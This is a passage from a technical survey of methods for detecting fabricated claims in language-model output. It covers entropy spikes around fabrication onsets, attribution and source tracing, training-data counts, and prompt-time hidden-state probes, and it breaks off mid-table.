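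Snel and Oh compared fabricated tokens with all non-fabricated tokens, so some of their 0.8 may arise in this way. Chakrabarti's figures have a related weakness. Chakrabarti compared the onset of a fabrication with the five tokens before it, not with the first tokens of supported claims, but entropy may rise at the start of any new claim.

Deng and colleagues chose their control positions at random, which is the weakest comparison of all. The changes in entropy over a whole answer add up to its last value minus its first, so even if entropy ended 2 higher than it began in a 200-token answer, the average change at a random position would be only 0.01. The control value of 0.012 was therefore almost inevitable, and it means little that the jump at the onset was more than twenty times as large. Random control positions can also fall anywhere in the text, whereas the errors in a separate set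 of 270 answers were concentrated in the first fifth.

Deng and colleagues also measured how often such jumps occur. Their correction method, SEED, detects rises of more than 0.25 from one token to the next. These made up 10.1% of the steps in fabricated answers and 8.5% in correct ones. An alarm on every such rise would go off about ten times in a fabricated answer of 100 tokens, and eight or nine times in a correct answer of the same length.

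The overall level of entropy was no better a guide. In 2,000 further answers, average entropy was higher throughout in the correct ones, so an alarm for high entropy would tend to flag correct answers. SEED therefore adds a second condition and acts only if entropy is still below its average for the answer so far. It then strengthens the image information for two steps. This raised average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks by 3.2 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The gain shows that the correction helps on balance, but not that its triggers came before the errors.

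A fair test would compare fabricated names and dates with correct ones. For short answers, Gabriel and Wang's trivia test (section 2) comes close. It compared right and wrong answers at the same position, and entropy still separated them well, so the jump at the onset is probably more than a side effect of where names and dates occur. For longer text, Itkin's pairs of answers from the same model come closest among the four onset studies, and the gap there was small.

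### Claims of an earlier warning

*Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) describes connecting words such as "Therefore" and "However" as precursors of fabrication when models reason about images. It reports that these words have high entropy and that fabrications overwhelmingly begin at them. But if a fabrication begins at "Therefore", the entropy spike there coincides with the onset. The spike is an early warning only if the onset is defined as the first false word, which comes later in the sentence. The paper also notes that such transitions are uncertain by nature, so using these spikes as a warning would require measuring what share of the transitions lead to an error.

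Entropy may behave differently around reasoning errors than around invented facts. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the average entropy of a segment of reasoning rises sharply where the reasoning first fails and stays higher in the faulty segments that follow. Chakrabarti's spikes, by contrast, vanish within a token or two. The difference may be because a faulty argument keeps running into difficulties, while an invented birthplace needs no further support. Because the 2026 paper averages entropy over whole segments, its results can't show whether entropy rose before or after the first wrong token.

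Two other papers report lead times in tokens, but neither measures entropy. In *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, Badu (2026) trained a detector on how a token's hidden state changes from layer to layer. Its risk score crosses the alarm threshold "within 1.2 ± 0.4 tokens" of the first factual error, which could mean before or after it. In Badu's example, the score spikes near "Zurich" in "The capital of France is Zurich". An alarm one token after "Zurich" could stop the rest of the answer, but a user watching the text stream would already have seen the mistake.

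Badu also reports that stopping at the alarm saves 18.4 later tokens on average in fabricated answers. That is useful for limiting the damage, but it does not settle the direction either. For tokens in fabricated names, precision was 71.8% and the hit rate 68.4%, which means that about 28% of the flagged tokens were sound and about 32% of the fabricated ones went unflagged. These percentages measure how well PoP locates false names, not how early it does so. (Section 5 covers detectors that read hidden states during generation.)

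*Structural Rigidity and the 57-Token Predictive Window* (Ruddell, 2026) reports the longest lead time. Ruddell gave models an arithmetic problem with instructions that pushed them toward a wrong answer, and measured the ratio of the hidden states' acceleration to their velocity, which indicates how abruptly they changed course. In Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, the signal appeared at token 35, which was 57 tokens, or about 1.9 seconds, before the model settled on the wrong answer at token 92.

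This window appeared in only one model and one configuration. It vanished when Ruddell used the model's standard chat formatting, and the detection rate dropped to 34% when the software picked tokens with some randomness. The task also differs from ordinary fabrication because the model could solve the problem, but the prompt pushed it away from the right answer.

Ruddell then tested five models in eight configurations on nine prompts that invited fabrication, such as questions about obscure facts, false premises and a fictional report. None of the 72 combinations produced an advance signal. Ruddell concludes that measurements of this kind cannot detect factual fabrication, but the test is too weak to show that. Ruddell did not systematically save the outputs, so we cannot rule out that some models corrected a false premise instead of inventing anything.

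The detection rule may also have contributed to the null result. It required the signal to persist for three consecutive tokens, so it rejected one brief spike about five times as high as Phi-3-mini's peak in the arithmetic test. If a fabrication affects the signal for only one token, as the entropy results suggest, such a rule would miss it.

### Why later tokens look confident

Once a model has written an error, its later predictions depend partly on that error. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Zurich" into "Zur" and "ich". After the model writes "The capital of France is Zur", the next token is almost certain to be "ich". The low entropy at that point reflects the spelling of Zurich and provides no evidence about the capital of France. The same can happen over longer stretches of text, as when an invented employer makes a matching city and job title more likely.

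Chakrabarti measures what entropy misses by comparing the model with a stronger one. For each possible next token x, the disagreement between them is

δ(x) = log p(x) − log q(x)

where p is the model's probability and q is the stronger model's. The variance of δ over the tokens that the model might pick is what Chakrabarti calls risk. Suppose that the model gives one token 0.9 and another 0.1. Its entropy is 0.33, whatever the stronger model's probabilities are. If the stronger model also gives 0.9 and 0.1, the standard deviation of δ is zero. If it gives 0.999 and 0.001, the standard deviation is 1.41. Nothing in the first model's own distribution distinguishes the two cases.

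After the onset, the disagreement measured by this standard deviation faded more slowly than the model's own entropy. When the stronger model was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, the standard deviation took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to halve, while the entropy took less than one. The difference was smaller when Chakrabarti used DeepSeek-V3 as the stronger model, with half-lives of about 1.5 tokens for the standard deviation and 0.4 for the entropy.

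A fabrication is also more likely after another fabrication. In the 8-billion-parameter model's answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, 50% of the claims that followed an unsupported one were also unsupported, compared with 29% of those that followed a supported one. Some of this difference may arise because some topics are harder than others, although counting only mixed answers reduces that problem. To test whether the period after the onset matters, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to damp the disagreement wherever it became large. This reduced the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%, but it requires running the stronger model alongside the first.

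Semantic entropy also falls after the first fabrication. For the 8-billion-parameter model, its mean was 0.255 on the 650 fabrications that opened a run and 0.167 on the 1,448 that followed directly in the same run. A monitor that starts mid-run would therefore be checking the fabrications that are hardest to detect. But even a slightly late warning at the first fabrication would still precede most of the fabrications in these runs.

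A detector can use this pattern by carrying information forward from the onset. In RAGTruth, Itkin found that a token has a 90.2% chance of being fabricated if the previous token was, and a 0.6% chance if the previous token was sound. Itkin trained a small recurrent network, which passes information from token to token, on 33 measurements of the text, covering overlap with the source document, contradictions of it, and TinyLlama's predictions. The network's AUROC was 0.840, compared with 0.730 for a simpler classifier that scored each token separately. The order of the tokens matters, since shuffling them reduced the network's score to 0.791.

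However, this detector reads the answer in both directions. It gave tokens shortly before an onset a fabrication probability of about 0.50, rising to 0.62 inside the span. The first figure cannot be taken as an early warning, because the network had already read the fabricated words that came next. A version that read only forward had an AUROC of 0.802, but it could not have run unchanged during generation either, because its inputs included each token's relative position in the finished answer.

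Finding the onset itself was much harder. Itkin counted a detection as correct if it came within three tokens of an onset. Even with the whole answer available, the two-way network had a hit rate of 29.8% and a precision of 17.1%, which means about five of every six onset alarms were false.

### Models that do not write from left to right

Diffusion language models start with a row of blank positions and fill them over many passes, called denoising steps, not necessarily from left to right. For these models, "before" a fabrication therefore means at an earlier step rather than at an earlier word.

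Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking in Spikes*, averaged the entropy over the positions that were still blank. The average generally fell as the text filled in, but it rose sharply at a few steps. In two models that accept images, 71% and 62% of these spikes came in the first half of the process, and about 80% of fabricated tokens were in the spike region. The average can also rise without any position becoming more uncertain, because the models fill their most confident positions first, which removes low values from the average.

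By contrast, *TRE* (2026) adds up the entropy of only the tokens that the model fills in at each step. On this measure, fabricated and sound answers differ little at first and separate mainly near the end. The two results are compatible because the first measure covers all the remaining blanks and this one covers only the tokens being filled in. But an alarm based on the first would come near the start of the process, while one based on the second would come in the last steps, leaving little time to change the answer.

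## Does a claim with no traceable source give itself away?

In long answers, entropy jumps only when the fabrication begins. Tracing a claim to its source provides a different kind of evidence. If a model invents a birthplace, the search should find no source. This absence is the attribution void from section 1.

Researchers have tried to trace claims to the wording of the prompt, supplied documents, the model's stored knowledge and its training data. Failure to find a source in any of these places has not proved a dependable sign of fabrication by itself. Some tracing methods predict fabrication fairly well, but they feed a hundred or more measurements to a trained classifier, which can pick up much besides a missing source.

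### No clear source in the prompt

If a model answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany, the word "Germany" should matter far more to the answer than "what" or "the". Integrated gradients is a method for measuring this. It starts from a blank input, in which every token vector is filled with zeros, and moves in small steps to the real prompt. At each step, it computes how much a slight change in each input number would change the probability of the answer. The attribution to input number j is

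φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b))/∂xⱼ dt

where x is the real input, b is the blank one, and F is the probability of the answer token. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(b), so they divide the answer's probability among the inputs.

*On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar, 2024) uses this method to look for fabrications. Each token is represented by thousands of input numbers, each with its own attribution, so the paper scores the token by the length of its attribution vector. This discards the signs, so a word that made the answer less likely can count as much as one that made it more likely.

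Attribution entropy then applies the entropy formula to the tokens' shares of the total score. If four tokens have shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the attribution entropy is 0.59, and if their shares are equal, it is 1.39. Snyder and colleagues expected high values for fabrications, because a model without the fact would have no particular token to rely on.

Two questions to Falcon-40B fit this idea. The model correctly placed the resort town of Sliema in Malta, and the attributions concentrated on "town" and "island". When asked which Scottish hero became guardian of Scotland in 1297, it answered Robert the Bruce instead of William Wallace, and the attributions spread over the whole question. But even the first example is odd, because the word that determines the answer is "Sliema", not "town" or "island".

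The full experiment covered two sizes each of OpenLLaMA, OPT and Falcon, open models with 6.7 to 40 billion parameters that are now several generations old. Snyder and colleagues asked them 7,000 to 10,000 questions in each of four sets, covering trivia, capitals, company founders and birthplaces. Falcon-40B had both the lowest accuracy, 6% on birthplaces, and the highest, 67% on trivia. A reply counted as a fabrication if it contained no accepted answer, and this rule agreed with human judgment in 98 of 100 cases.

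They took four kinds of measurement at the first generated position and trained a small neural network on each to predict whether the answer would be wrong. The ranges below cover all the models and question sets, including a fifth set that pooled the other four.

| Measurement at the first position | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.34–0.68 |
| Next-token probabilities | 0.59–0.72 |
| Self-attention scores, last layer | 0.61–0.81 |
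| Fully connected activations, last layer | 0.64–0.82 |

Integrated gradients did worst, although they required 50 extra steps of computation and the other measurements required none. Their AUROC was below 0.5 in 15 of the 24 pairings of a model with a single question set. With roughly 1,500 to 2,000 test questions in each set, a value as low as 0.34 is hard to attribute to chance and may reflect a fault in how that classifier was trained or scored.

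The simpler hypothesis, that fabrications have higher attribution entropy, also failed. Their attribution entropy was slightly higher on trivia questions but lower on average on the three single-topic sets, and all the differences were small. The entropy of the next-token probabilities was slightly higher for fabrications in most cases, but not all.

This may be partly because integrated gradients was applied at the first generated token. About 96% of the replies began with a line break, so the method usually measured which words made the model start a new line, not which words led to "Malta". However, combining the measurements over all the generated tokens brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary runs. The internal activations predicted errors even at the line break (see section 5).

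### No source in the supplied documents

The search is more promising when the answer's expected source is known. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Boer, Brink and Ulmer, 2026) describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that customers could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. No such rule existed, and a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable. If the prompt had contained the airline's policy, a tracing method could have checked whether the chatbot's answer drew on it.

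The most direct measurement uses attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes when a layer updates a token's vector. Each layer has several attention heads with separate weights, and within a head, a token's weights on itself and all earlier tokens add up to 1. If the weights on the document are low when the model writes a figure, the figure may not come from it.

#### Errors that sampling misses

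*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) compares attention methods with sampling methods on six open models. It separates errors caused by missing knowledge from errors that contradict or go beyond the text supplied in the prompt.

Semantic entropy was best at detecting errors caused by missing knowledge, but it did poorly at detecting answers unfaithful to the prompt. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B answered questions about passages that contradicted themselves. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.469 and ordinary token entropy 0.510, both close to guessing, while the best attention method reached 0.722. The model seems to give similar answers each time it is asked about a contradictory passage, which keeps semantic entropy low. This fits the low entropy that Liang and colleagues measured when a prompt contradicted what their model had learned.

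The attention method adapts an earlier score called RAUQ, which computes a running confidence c for each token:

cₜ = α pₜ + (1 − α) aₜ cₜ₋₁

Here pₜ is the token's probability, aₜ is an attention weight, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. In the original score, aₜ is the attention to the previous token. Hajji and colleagues replaced it with the average attention to all the input tokens. They averaged −log cₜ over the answer and took the highest value across all layers.

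The result shows that a score computed from a single answer can catch errors that sampling misses. It is weaker evidence that those errors can be detected from how little the model uses the document. The original score, which uses only the previous token, already had an AUROC of 0.709. Because attention weights add up to 1, their average over a 300-token passage cannot exceed 1/300. The second term of the formula is then close to zero, so the score hardly depends on attention.

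Something else must then separate this score from perplexity, which also depends on the tokens' average log-probability and had an AUROC of 0.504. One candidate is answer length. If the calculation starts with c₁ = p₁, only the later tokens carry the factor α, which makes longer answers look more uncertain. Hajji and colleagues also chose α to maximize the AUROC on the benchmarks they reported, which favors their method.

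#### Dividing a token's probability among seven sources

*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) traces each token in more detail, dividing its probability among the user's question, the retrieved documents, the answer so far, the current token, the model's fully connected layers (thought to store much of its knowledge), the initial token vector and the final normalization step.

The method converts the hidden state into token probabilities after every step inside the model, as if the model had stopped there. Suppose the token "1998" has a probability of 0.05 before a layer's attention step, 0.30 after it, and 0.70 after the fully connected step. Attention contributes 0.25 and the fully connected step 0.40. Over all the layers, these changes add up exactly to the token's final probability.

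Lu and colleagues divide attention's contribution less exactly. They split it among the heads in proportion to the exponential of each head's effect on the token's score, then among the input tokens by attention weight. An exponential is always positive, so the method gives some of the credit for raising the token's probability even to a head that lowered its score.

A high contribution from stored knowledge is normal for words such as "the" but suspicious for a name in a summary. Lu and colleagues therefore average the seven contributions separately for 18 parts of speech, and train a classifier on the resulting 126 numbers. On RAGTruth, the collection of document-based answers from section 3, the AUROC was:

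| Model | TPA | Strongest earlier method compared |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.787 | 0.761 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.821 | 0.826 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.910 | 0.842 |

These scores are useful, but they depend only partly on detecting missing sources. Nouns that draw little on the retrieved documents are a sign of fabrication. The classifier also relies on the contribution of the final normalization step, which rescales the hidden state and does not supply facts. Removing that contribution lowered F1, a measure that combines precision and hit rate, by 5.8% for Llama 3.

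This signal also means different things in different models. A large contribution from normalization to numbers suggests fabrication in the smaller Llama 2 model but a sound answer in the larger one. A threshold learned on one model could therefore flag sound answers as fabricated on another, even within the same family.

#### Wrong answers that do have a source

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) use circuit tracing to follow information through the whole model. This method replaces parts of the model with components that are easier to interpret and computes how much each one contributes to a chosen output token. The result is an attribution graph, in which the nodes are tokens at particular layers and the links show how strongly one node influences another.

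Guo and colleagues compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on each of three question sets that require combining several passages. The graphs of correct answers had longer chains of influence and denser links, while those of incorrect answers depended more on a few dominant nodes. A classifier trained on the graphs was 11.5% more accurate on average than asking the model whether its own answer was correct. That is a weak baseline, and the study did not compare the graphs with entropy or a simple probe.

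They also built 667 questions whose retrieved text mixed useful passages with distracting ones. The incorrect answers to these questions did have a source. They had stronger links than correct ones from the question to answer words taken from the retrieved text, and weaker links among the words of the question. The model seems to have relied on text that matched the question only superficially.

An intervention supports this explanation. When Guo and colleagues reduced attention to the retrieved text in the early layers and strengthened attention to and from the question, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. But they made three changes at once, so the result does not show which one mattered.

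#### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are tokens that attract a lot of attention although they carry little meaning, most often the marker at the start of the text. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) gives every token a sink score, roughly the average attention it receives from the tokens after it. The paper's detector, SinkProbe, feeds the highest few scores from each attention head to a simple classifier.

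Binkowski and colleagues tested SinkProbe on four open models and seven sets of factual, reading and arithmetic questions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.90, and it beat six other attention-based detectors in 23 of the 28 pairings of model and question set, but in 20 of those its lead over the runner-up was at most 1.4%. They explain the close results by showing that several of the rival measures also depend on sinks.

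A high sink score means only that attention is concentrated on a few tokens, not that a claim lacks a source. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* computed the scores over finished answers, although its lay summary places the disruption "right before a model hallucinates".

A version of SinkProbe that ran at the end of prefill would probably lose some accuracy. The strongest sink in each head is almost always in the prompt, but from the third strongest onward, sinks are increasingly in the answer. SinkProbe improved markedly as the number of sinks it used per head rose from two to five, so part of its signal comes from answer tokens that have not yet been generated when prefill ends.

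### No stored knowledge of the subject

When the user supplies no documents, the answer has to come from the model's memory. A direct check for a missing source would then test whether the model recognizes the subject of the question, which can be done before it answers.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Some features were active on the names of films, cities, songs and athletes that the model could answer questions about, and others were active on names that it could not.

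Strengthening an unknown-entity feature made the chat version of the model decline more questions, while strengthening a known-entity feature made it more likely to invent facts about names it did not know. These features are active at the last token of the name, so a monitor can read them during prefill.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of features leads the model to say it cannot answer. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates known-entity features, which suppress that default, and the model answers. A made-up name leaves the default in place, so the model declines.

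This mechanism can misfire when a model recognizes a name but cannot retrieve the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the familiar name suppressed the default, even though the model could not retrieve his papers. The model could then produce a plausible title from associations between Karpathy and the field.

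The known-entity signal therefore works best for obscure or invented subjects. It can fail for obscure details about well-known people, such as a professor's birthday, because a model may have learned the name but not the detail. A monitor that relied on this signal alone would miss such inventions. Probes trained to predict whether the answer itself will be wrong avoid this problem (section 5). Section 7 discusses suppressing features as a remedy.

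#### Memory or context?

A related check tests whether an answer comes from the model's memory or from the prompt. Boer and colleagues built a dataset for this, called AttriWiki, from 20,000 Wikipedia pages:

1. They picked names from each passage and tested whether the model could supply them without the passage.
2. If the model knew a name, they deleted it from the passage, so the model had to complete a sentence from memory.
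3. If it did not know the name, they left it in, so the model had to read it from the passage.
4. They recorded the hidden states during the answer and trained probes to tell the two cases apart.

On three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the better probes averaged an F1 of 0.91 to 0.93 across the two classes at the first generated token. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain only part of the probes' success.

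The probes also scored between 94% and nearly 100% on two outside question sets. However, one set always included a passage with the answer and the other never included a passage, so a classifier could have scored 100% just by detecting whether there was a passage. A better test paired questions that the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, and the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory. When the irrelevant passage contained the answer's exact wording, a simple linear probe's score fell to 0.72.

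Using the wrong source made errors more common. The error rate rose by up to about 70% when the answer required the model's memory but the model used a misleading passage, and by about 30% when the answer required the passage but the model used its memory. Many answers drawn from the right source were also wrong.

These probes have only two possible outputs, memory or passage, so they cannot indicate that the model had neither to draw on. Their training data contained no examples of invention, so their output for an invented answer has no clear meaning. They are better suited to systems with retrieved documents, where an answer from memory is a reason to check whether the model ignored the evidence.

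### No support in the training data

A model could not have memorized a fact that never appeared in its training data. Vendors of the leading models do not release that data, so Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, used the RedPajama models, whose 1.3 trillion tokens of training text are mostly public.

Zhang and colleagues built an index called a suffix array, which sorts every position in the text by the words that follow it, so software can count how often a phrase appears without scanning the whole collection. They counted sequences of one to five tokens from each question, shorter sequences from the answers, and key phrases such as "Communist Manifesto".

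The counts were weak predictors. For questions without a supplied passage, the counts from the question had an AUROC of about 0.6, and for questions with one they had no measurable value. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens was always better. Adding the counts to the log-probabilities improved a small decision tree, which had to sort equal numbers of right and wrong answers:

| Question set | Log-probability alone | With phrase counts |
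|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| CoQA (with passages) | 71.2% | 72.8% |

The large gain on NQ-Open is less impressive than it looks. A single threshold on log-probability reached 64.2%, better than the tree that used log-probability alone. Part of the improvement came from a branch that caught 57 wrong replies. In the published examples from that branch, the model wrote only "Q:", copying the prompt's format, which is a useful error to catch but not a fluent invention.

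The counts also show why missing text is a poor sign of fabrication. Models constantly handle word sequences that they never saw in training. In the NQ-Open questions, 21% of four-token sequences and 44% of five-token sequences never occurred in the training text. Even a phrase as ordinary as "asked king to send him" was missing.

How often an answer's wording appeared in the training text could be a misleading sign of whether the answer was correct. Very common phrases were often wrong because the model was repeating a stock pattern, while some rarer phrases were genuine names. The exception was CoQA, where answers are short spans copied from a passage, and more frequent answers were more likely to match the reference exactly.

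#### Influence functions

Counting phrases misses a source that states the same fact in other words. Influence functions avoid this by estimating how the model's output would change if a given training text had counted slightly more during training. The influence of a training text z on an answer q is

I(z, q) = ∇log p(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(z)

The two gradients measure how each parameter affects the probability of the answer and of the training text. The matrix H describes how the training loss curves as the parameters change. A text has high influence if learning it would also make the answer more probable.

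For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to compute its inverse directly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses an approximation that works for models of up to 52 billion parameters. The approximation still requires a gradient for every training text under consideration, so searching the whole training set during a conversation is impractical.

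These results also count against a simple test for unsupported claims. Influence was typically spread over many training texts, although a small fraction had much more than the rest. A true statement may therefore have no text that stands out as its source. High influence also does not show that a text supports a claim, because a text can make a false answer more probable by sharing its topic or style.

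### Why a missing source is ambiguous

A claim may appear to have no source because the tracing method failed to find it. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) studied long conversations in which an AI agent uses tools and restates the results. In one, an airline's agent told a customer that travel insurance would provide a full refund. The claim was based on the health reason the customer gave and on an insurance record from many turns earlier. An ordinary tracing method gave its highest score to a recent message confirming the cancellation, which did not mention eligibility for insurance.

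Single-pass tracing missed the original sources because the agent had already incorporated them into an intermediate message. Tang and colleagues therefore repeat the tracing on each intermediate message until they reach the user's words or a tool's output. On conversations from one benchmark, this raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models and two attention-based methods. Anyone who took a failed single-pass trace to mean that a claim had no source would have flagged many well-supported claims.

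Recursive tracing has the opposite weakness. By default, Tokengeist keeps up to three of the highest-scoring earlier messages at each step, however low their scores, so it returns a source even for an invented claim. Attention methods in general have this problem because the weights always add up to 1, even when there is no real source. A "void" is therefore only a score below a threshold that somebody has chosen.

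A correct answer may also have no single source. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither passage alone states where the film's director was born. Arithmetic on the figures in a report can produce a number that appears nowhere in the report. This may be why the studies disagree about which attribution pattern indicates a correct answer. Snyder and colleagues expected spread-out attributions to mark fabrications, while Guo and colleagues found that correct answers to multi-step questions drew on more widely distributed evidence. Spread-out attributions could therefore suggest a fabrication for one kind of question and a correct answer for another.

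Conversely, a false claim can have a traceable source, such as a popular misconception (section 1) or a distracting passage, so finding a source doesn't show that a claim is true. Tang and colleagues include false statements in their benchmark and mark the earlier messages that led to them. Tracing these statements helps a reviewer see where the error entered the conversation.

### What can be computed before the first token

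Before the model produces any output, there is no claim to trace. The measurements available at that point concern the question, or the token that the model is about to produce:

| Measurement | Earliest point |
|---|---|
| Training-data counts for the question | before the model runs |
| Known-entity features | during prefill, at the end of the name |
| Integrated gradients for the likeliest first token | end of prefill |
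| Memory-or-context probe | first generated token |
| Attention to the supplied documents | each token, as the model generates it |
| TPA and SinkProbe, as tested | after the answer |
| Attribution graphs, as tested | after the answer |
| Training-data counts for the answer | after the answer |

Known-entity features are the most promising of the early measurements because researchers have shown that they influence whether the model answers. However, they indicate only whether the subject is familiar to the model. Integrated gradients at the end of prefill are limited because the most likely first token may contain none of the answer, a problem Snyder and colleagues also encountered.

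Some of the later methods could run earlier than they did in the experiments. TPA divides a token's probability without using later tokens, and Lu and colleagues propose monitoring this division during generation. However, their classifier averages over the whole answer, and they have not tested one that doesn't. For now, a system that traces the claim itself has to let the model draft it, then hold the draft back while the trace runs.

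## Do the model's hidden states warn earlier and better than entropy?

Tracing a claim has to wait until the model has drafted it, but a probe can give a warning at the end of prefill, before the model generates any tokens. On short questions about a supplied passage, the best of these early probes come close to classifiers that see the whole answer. In long answers, probes that score each token detect fabricated names and dates much better than entropy does, but only as the model generates them. On trivia questions, whether probes outperform entropy depends on the model, and entropy is sometimes better.

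### Building a probe

The basic recipe for a prompt-time probe has five steps:

1. Collect several thousand prompts of the kind the system will face.
2. Let the model answer them, and label each answer 0 (sound) or 1 (fabricated) by comparing it with a reference answer or asking another model to judge it.
3. Save the hidden state h of the last prompt token at a chosen layer.
4. Fit a logistic classifier to the pairs of states and labels.
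5. For a new prompt, compute the classifier's score at the end of prefill and compare it with a threshold.

The score is

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. If w·h + b is 2, the estimated risk of fabrication is 0.88; if it is −2, 0.12. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimize the cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], averaged over the training prompts, where y is the label. A hidden state in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 4,096 numbers, so a probe for it has only 4,097 parameters.

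The last prompt token's hidden state is the natural one to probe because it can draw on the whole prompt. The model also computes its first next-token distribution from that token's final-layer state, so when a reply opens with the answer, the state must contain at least as much information as first-token entropy. A probe may still do worse than entropy because it has to learn which of the state's thousands of numbers matter from a limited number of labels.

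The clearer advantage of hidden-state probes is timing. First-token entropy isn't useful until the model reaches the token that carries the answer, but a probe can predict at the end of prefill whether the answer will be wrong, because it is trained on labels for the answer rather than the opening word.

### Forerunners

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues studied how well models can judge whether they know an answer. In one method, the model rates an answer it has already proposed. Three probes from 2024 need no proposed answer, but their developers tested them on models that are now several generations old.

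Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, built KEEN, a probe that predicts what share of questions about a person or thing a model will answer correctly. They gave the model only the words "This document describes" and the subject's name, then averaged the name's hidden states over three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model to get KEEN's input. Across six models, KEEN's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the true shares, while Wikipedia page views, a simple measure of fame, reached at most 0.32. But KEEN gives each subject a single score, so like the known-entity features in section 4, it can miss errors about obscure details of a familiar subject.

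In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a small neural network to predict fabrication by Llama 2 from its hidden state at the last token of the query. Accuracy averaged 84% over 15 kinds of task, from translation to summarization. Their labeling rule may have raised this figure, because it left out borderline answers by assigning a label only when three automatic measures agreed. The network could also tell BBC headlines from 2020, which the model had probably seen in training, from headlines of 2024, with an accuracy of 80%. It may be detecting missing training data, but names and topics typical of each year could produce the same result.

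*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) trained a logistic probe to predict from the model's hidden states whether a prompt's semantic entropy is high. Training requires ten sampled answers per prompt but no reference answers, and the trained probe needs no sampling. Its AUROC ranged from 0.7 to 0.95 across models and datasets near the end of the answer, and was slightly lower at the last prompt token.

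Those figures measure how well the probe reproduces semantic entropy, not how well it detects fabrications. Some of the highest came from a set of biomedical questions, many of them yes-or-no. Such questions rarely have high semantic entropy, so Kossen and colleagues suspect that the probe mostly recognized the type of question. The probe must also miss errors that the model repeats in every sample, because semantic entropy misses them. The probe's main advantage was on tasks absent from its training data, where it beat probes trained on right-or-wrong labels by 0.02 to 0.11 in AUROC, though it did not match the sampling methods.

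### A better label than one greedy answer

Most prompt-time probes learn from labels based on a single greedy answer to each prompt. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) argue in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* that these labels are noisy because the same prompt can lead to both right and wrong answers. In section 2's example, where the correct answer is split over three spellings, greedy decoding picks a wrong answer, so the label is 1 even though the chance of a wrong answer is only 0.40. Conversely, if the correct answer has probability 0.30 and seven wrong ones have 0.10 each, the label is 0 even though 70% of sampled answers would be wrong.

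Miftakhova and Zaytsev replace the label with a soft target, the share of wrong answers among ten samples:

ŷ = (number of wrong answers) / 10

They draw the samples at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They prove that ŷ equals the true error probability on average and that no other unbiased estimate from the same samples has a lower variance, just as when estimating a coin's bias by counting heads. The estimate is still rough, with a standard error of 0.16 for ten samples when the true risk is 0.5. Training then uses the same cross-entropy as before, with ŷ in place of y. For a prompt with ŷ = 0.7, the loss is lowest at p = 0.7, so training no longer pushes the probe's prediction toward 0 or 1 when the model answers a prompt correctly only some of the time.

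How much this matters depends partly on how the finished system picks its tokens. If it always decodes greedily, the greedy label is the outcome a warning should predict. The soft target can then help only indirectly, by marking which training prompts are close calls.

The second change concerns which states the probe uses. Instead of taking a plain average over the prompt, the attention probe takes a weighted one:

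αⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

h̄ = Σⱼ αⱼ hⱼ

p = σ(w·h̄ + b)

Here hⱼ is the hidden state of prompt token j, and q is a vector that the probe learns along with w and b. If q·h is 2 for one of three tokens and 0 for the other two, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. These probe weights are separate from the language model's own attention weights.

### How much is lost by not seeing the answer

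Miftakhova and Zaytsev tested five instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, none larger than 9 billion parameters. The questions came from three collections, and each included a passage to answer from. SQuAD questions ask about one passage, Natural Questions are real search queries, and HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. Averaged over the five models, the AUROC values are:

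| Signal | Available | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
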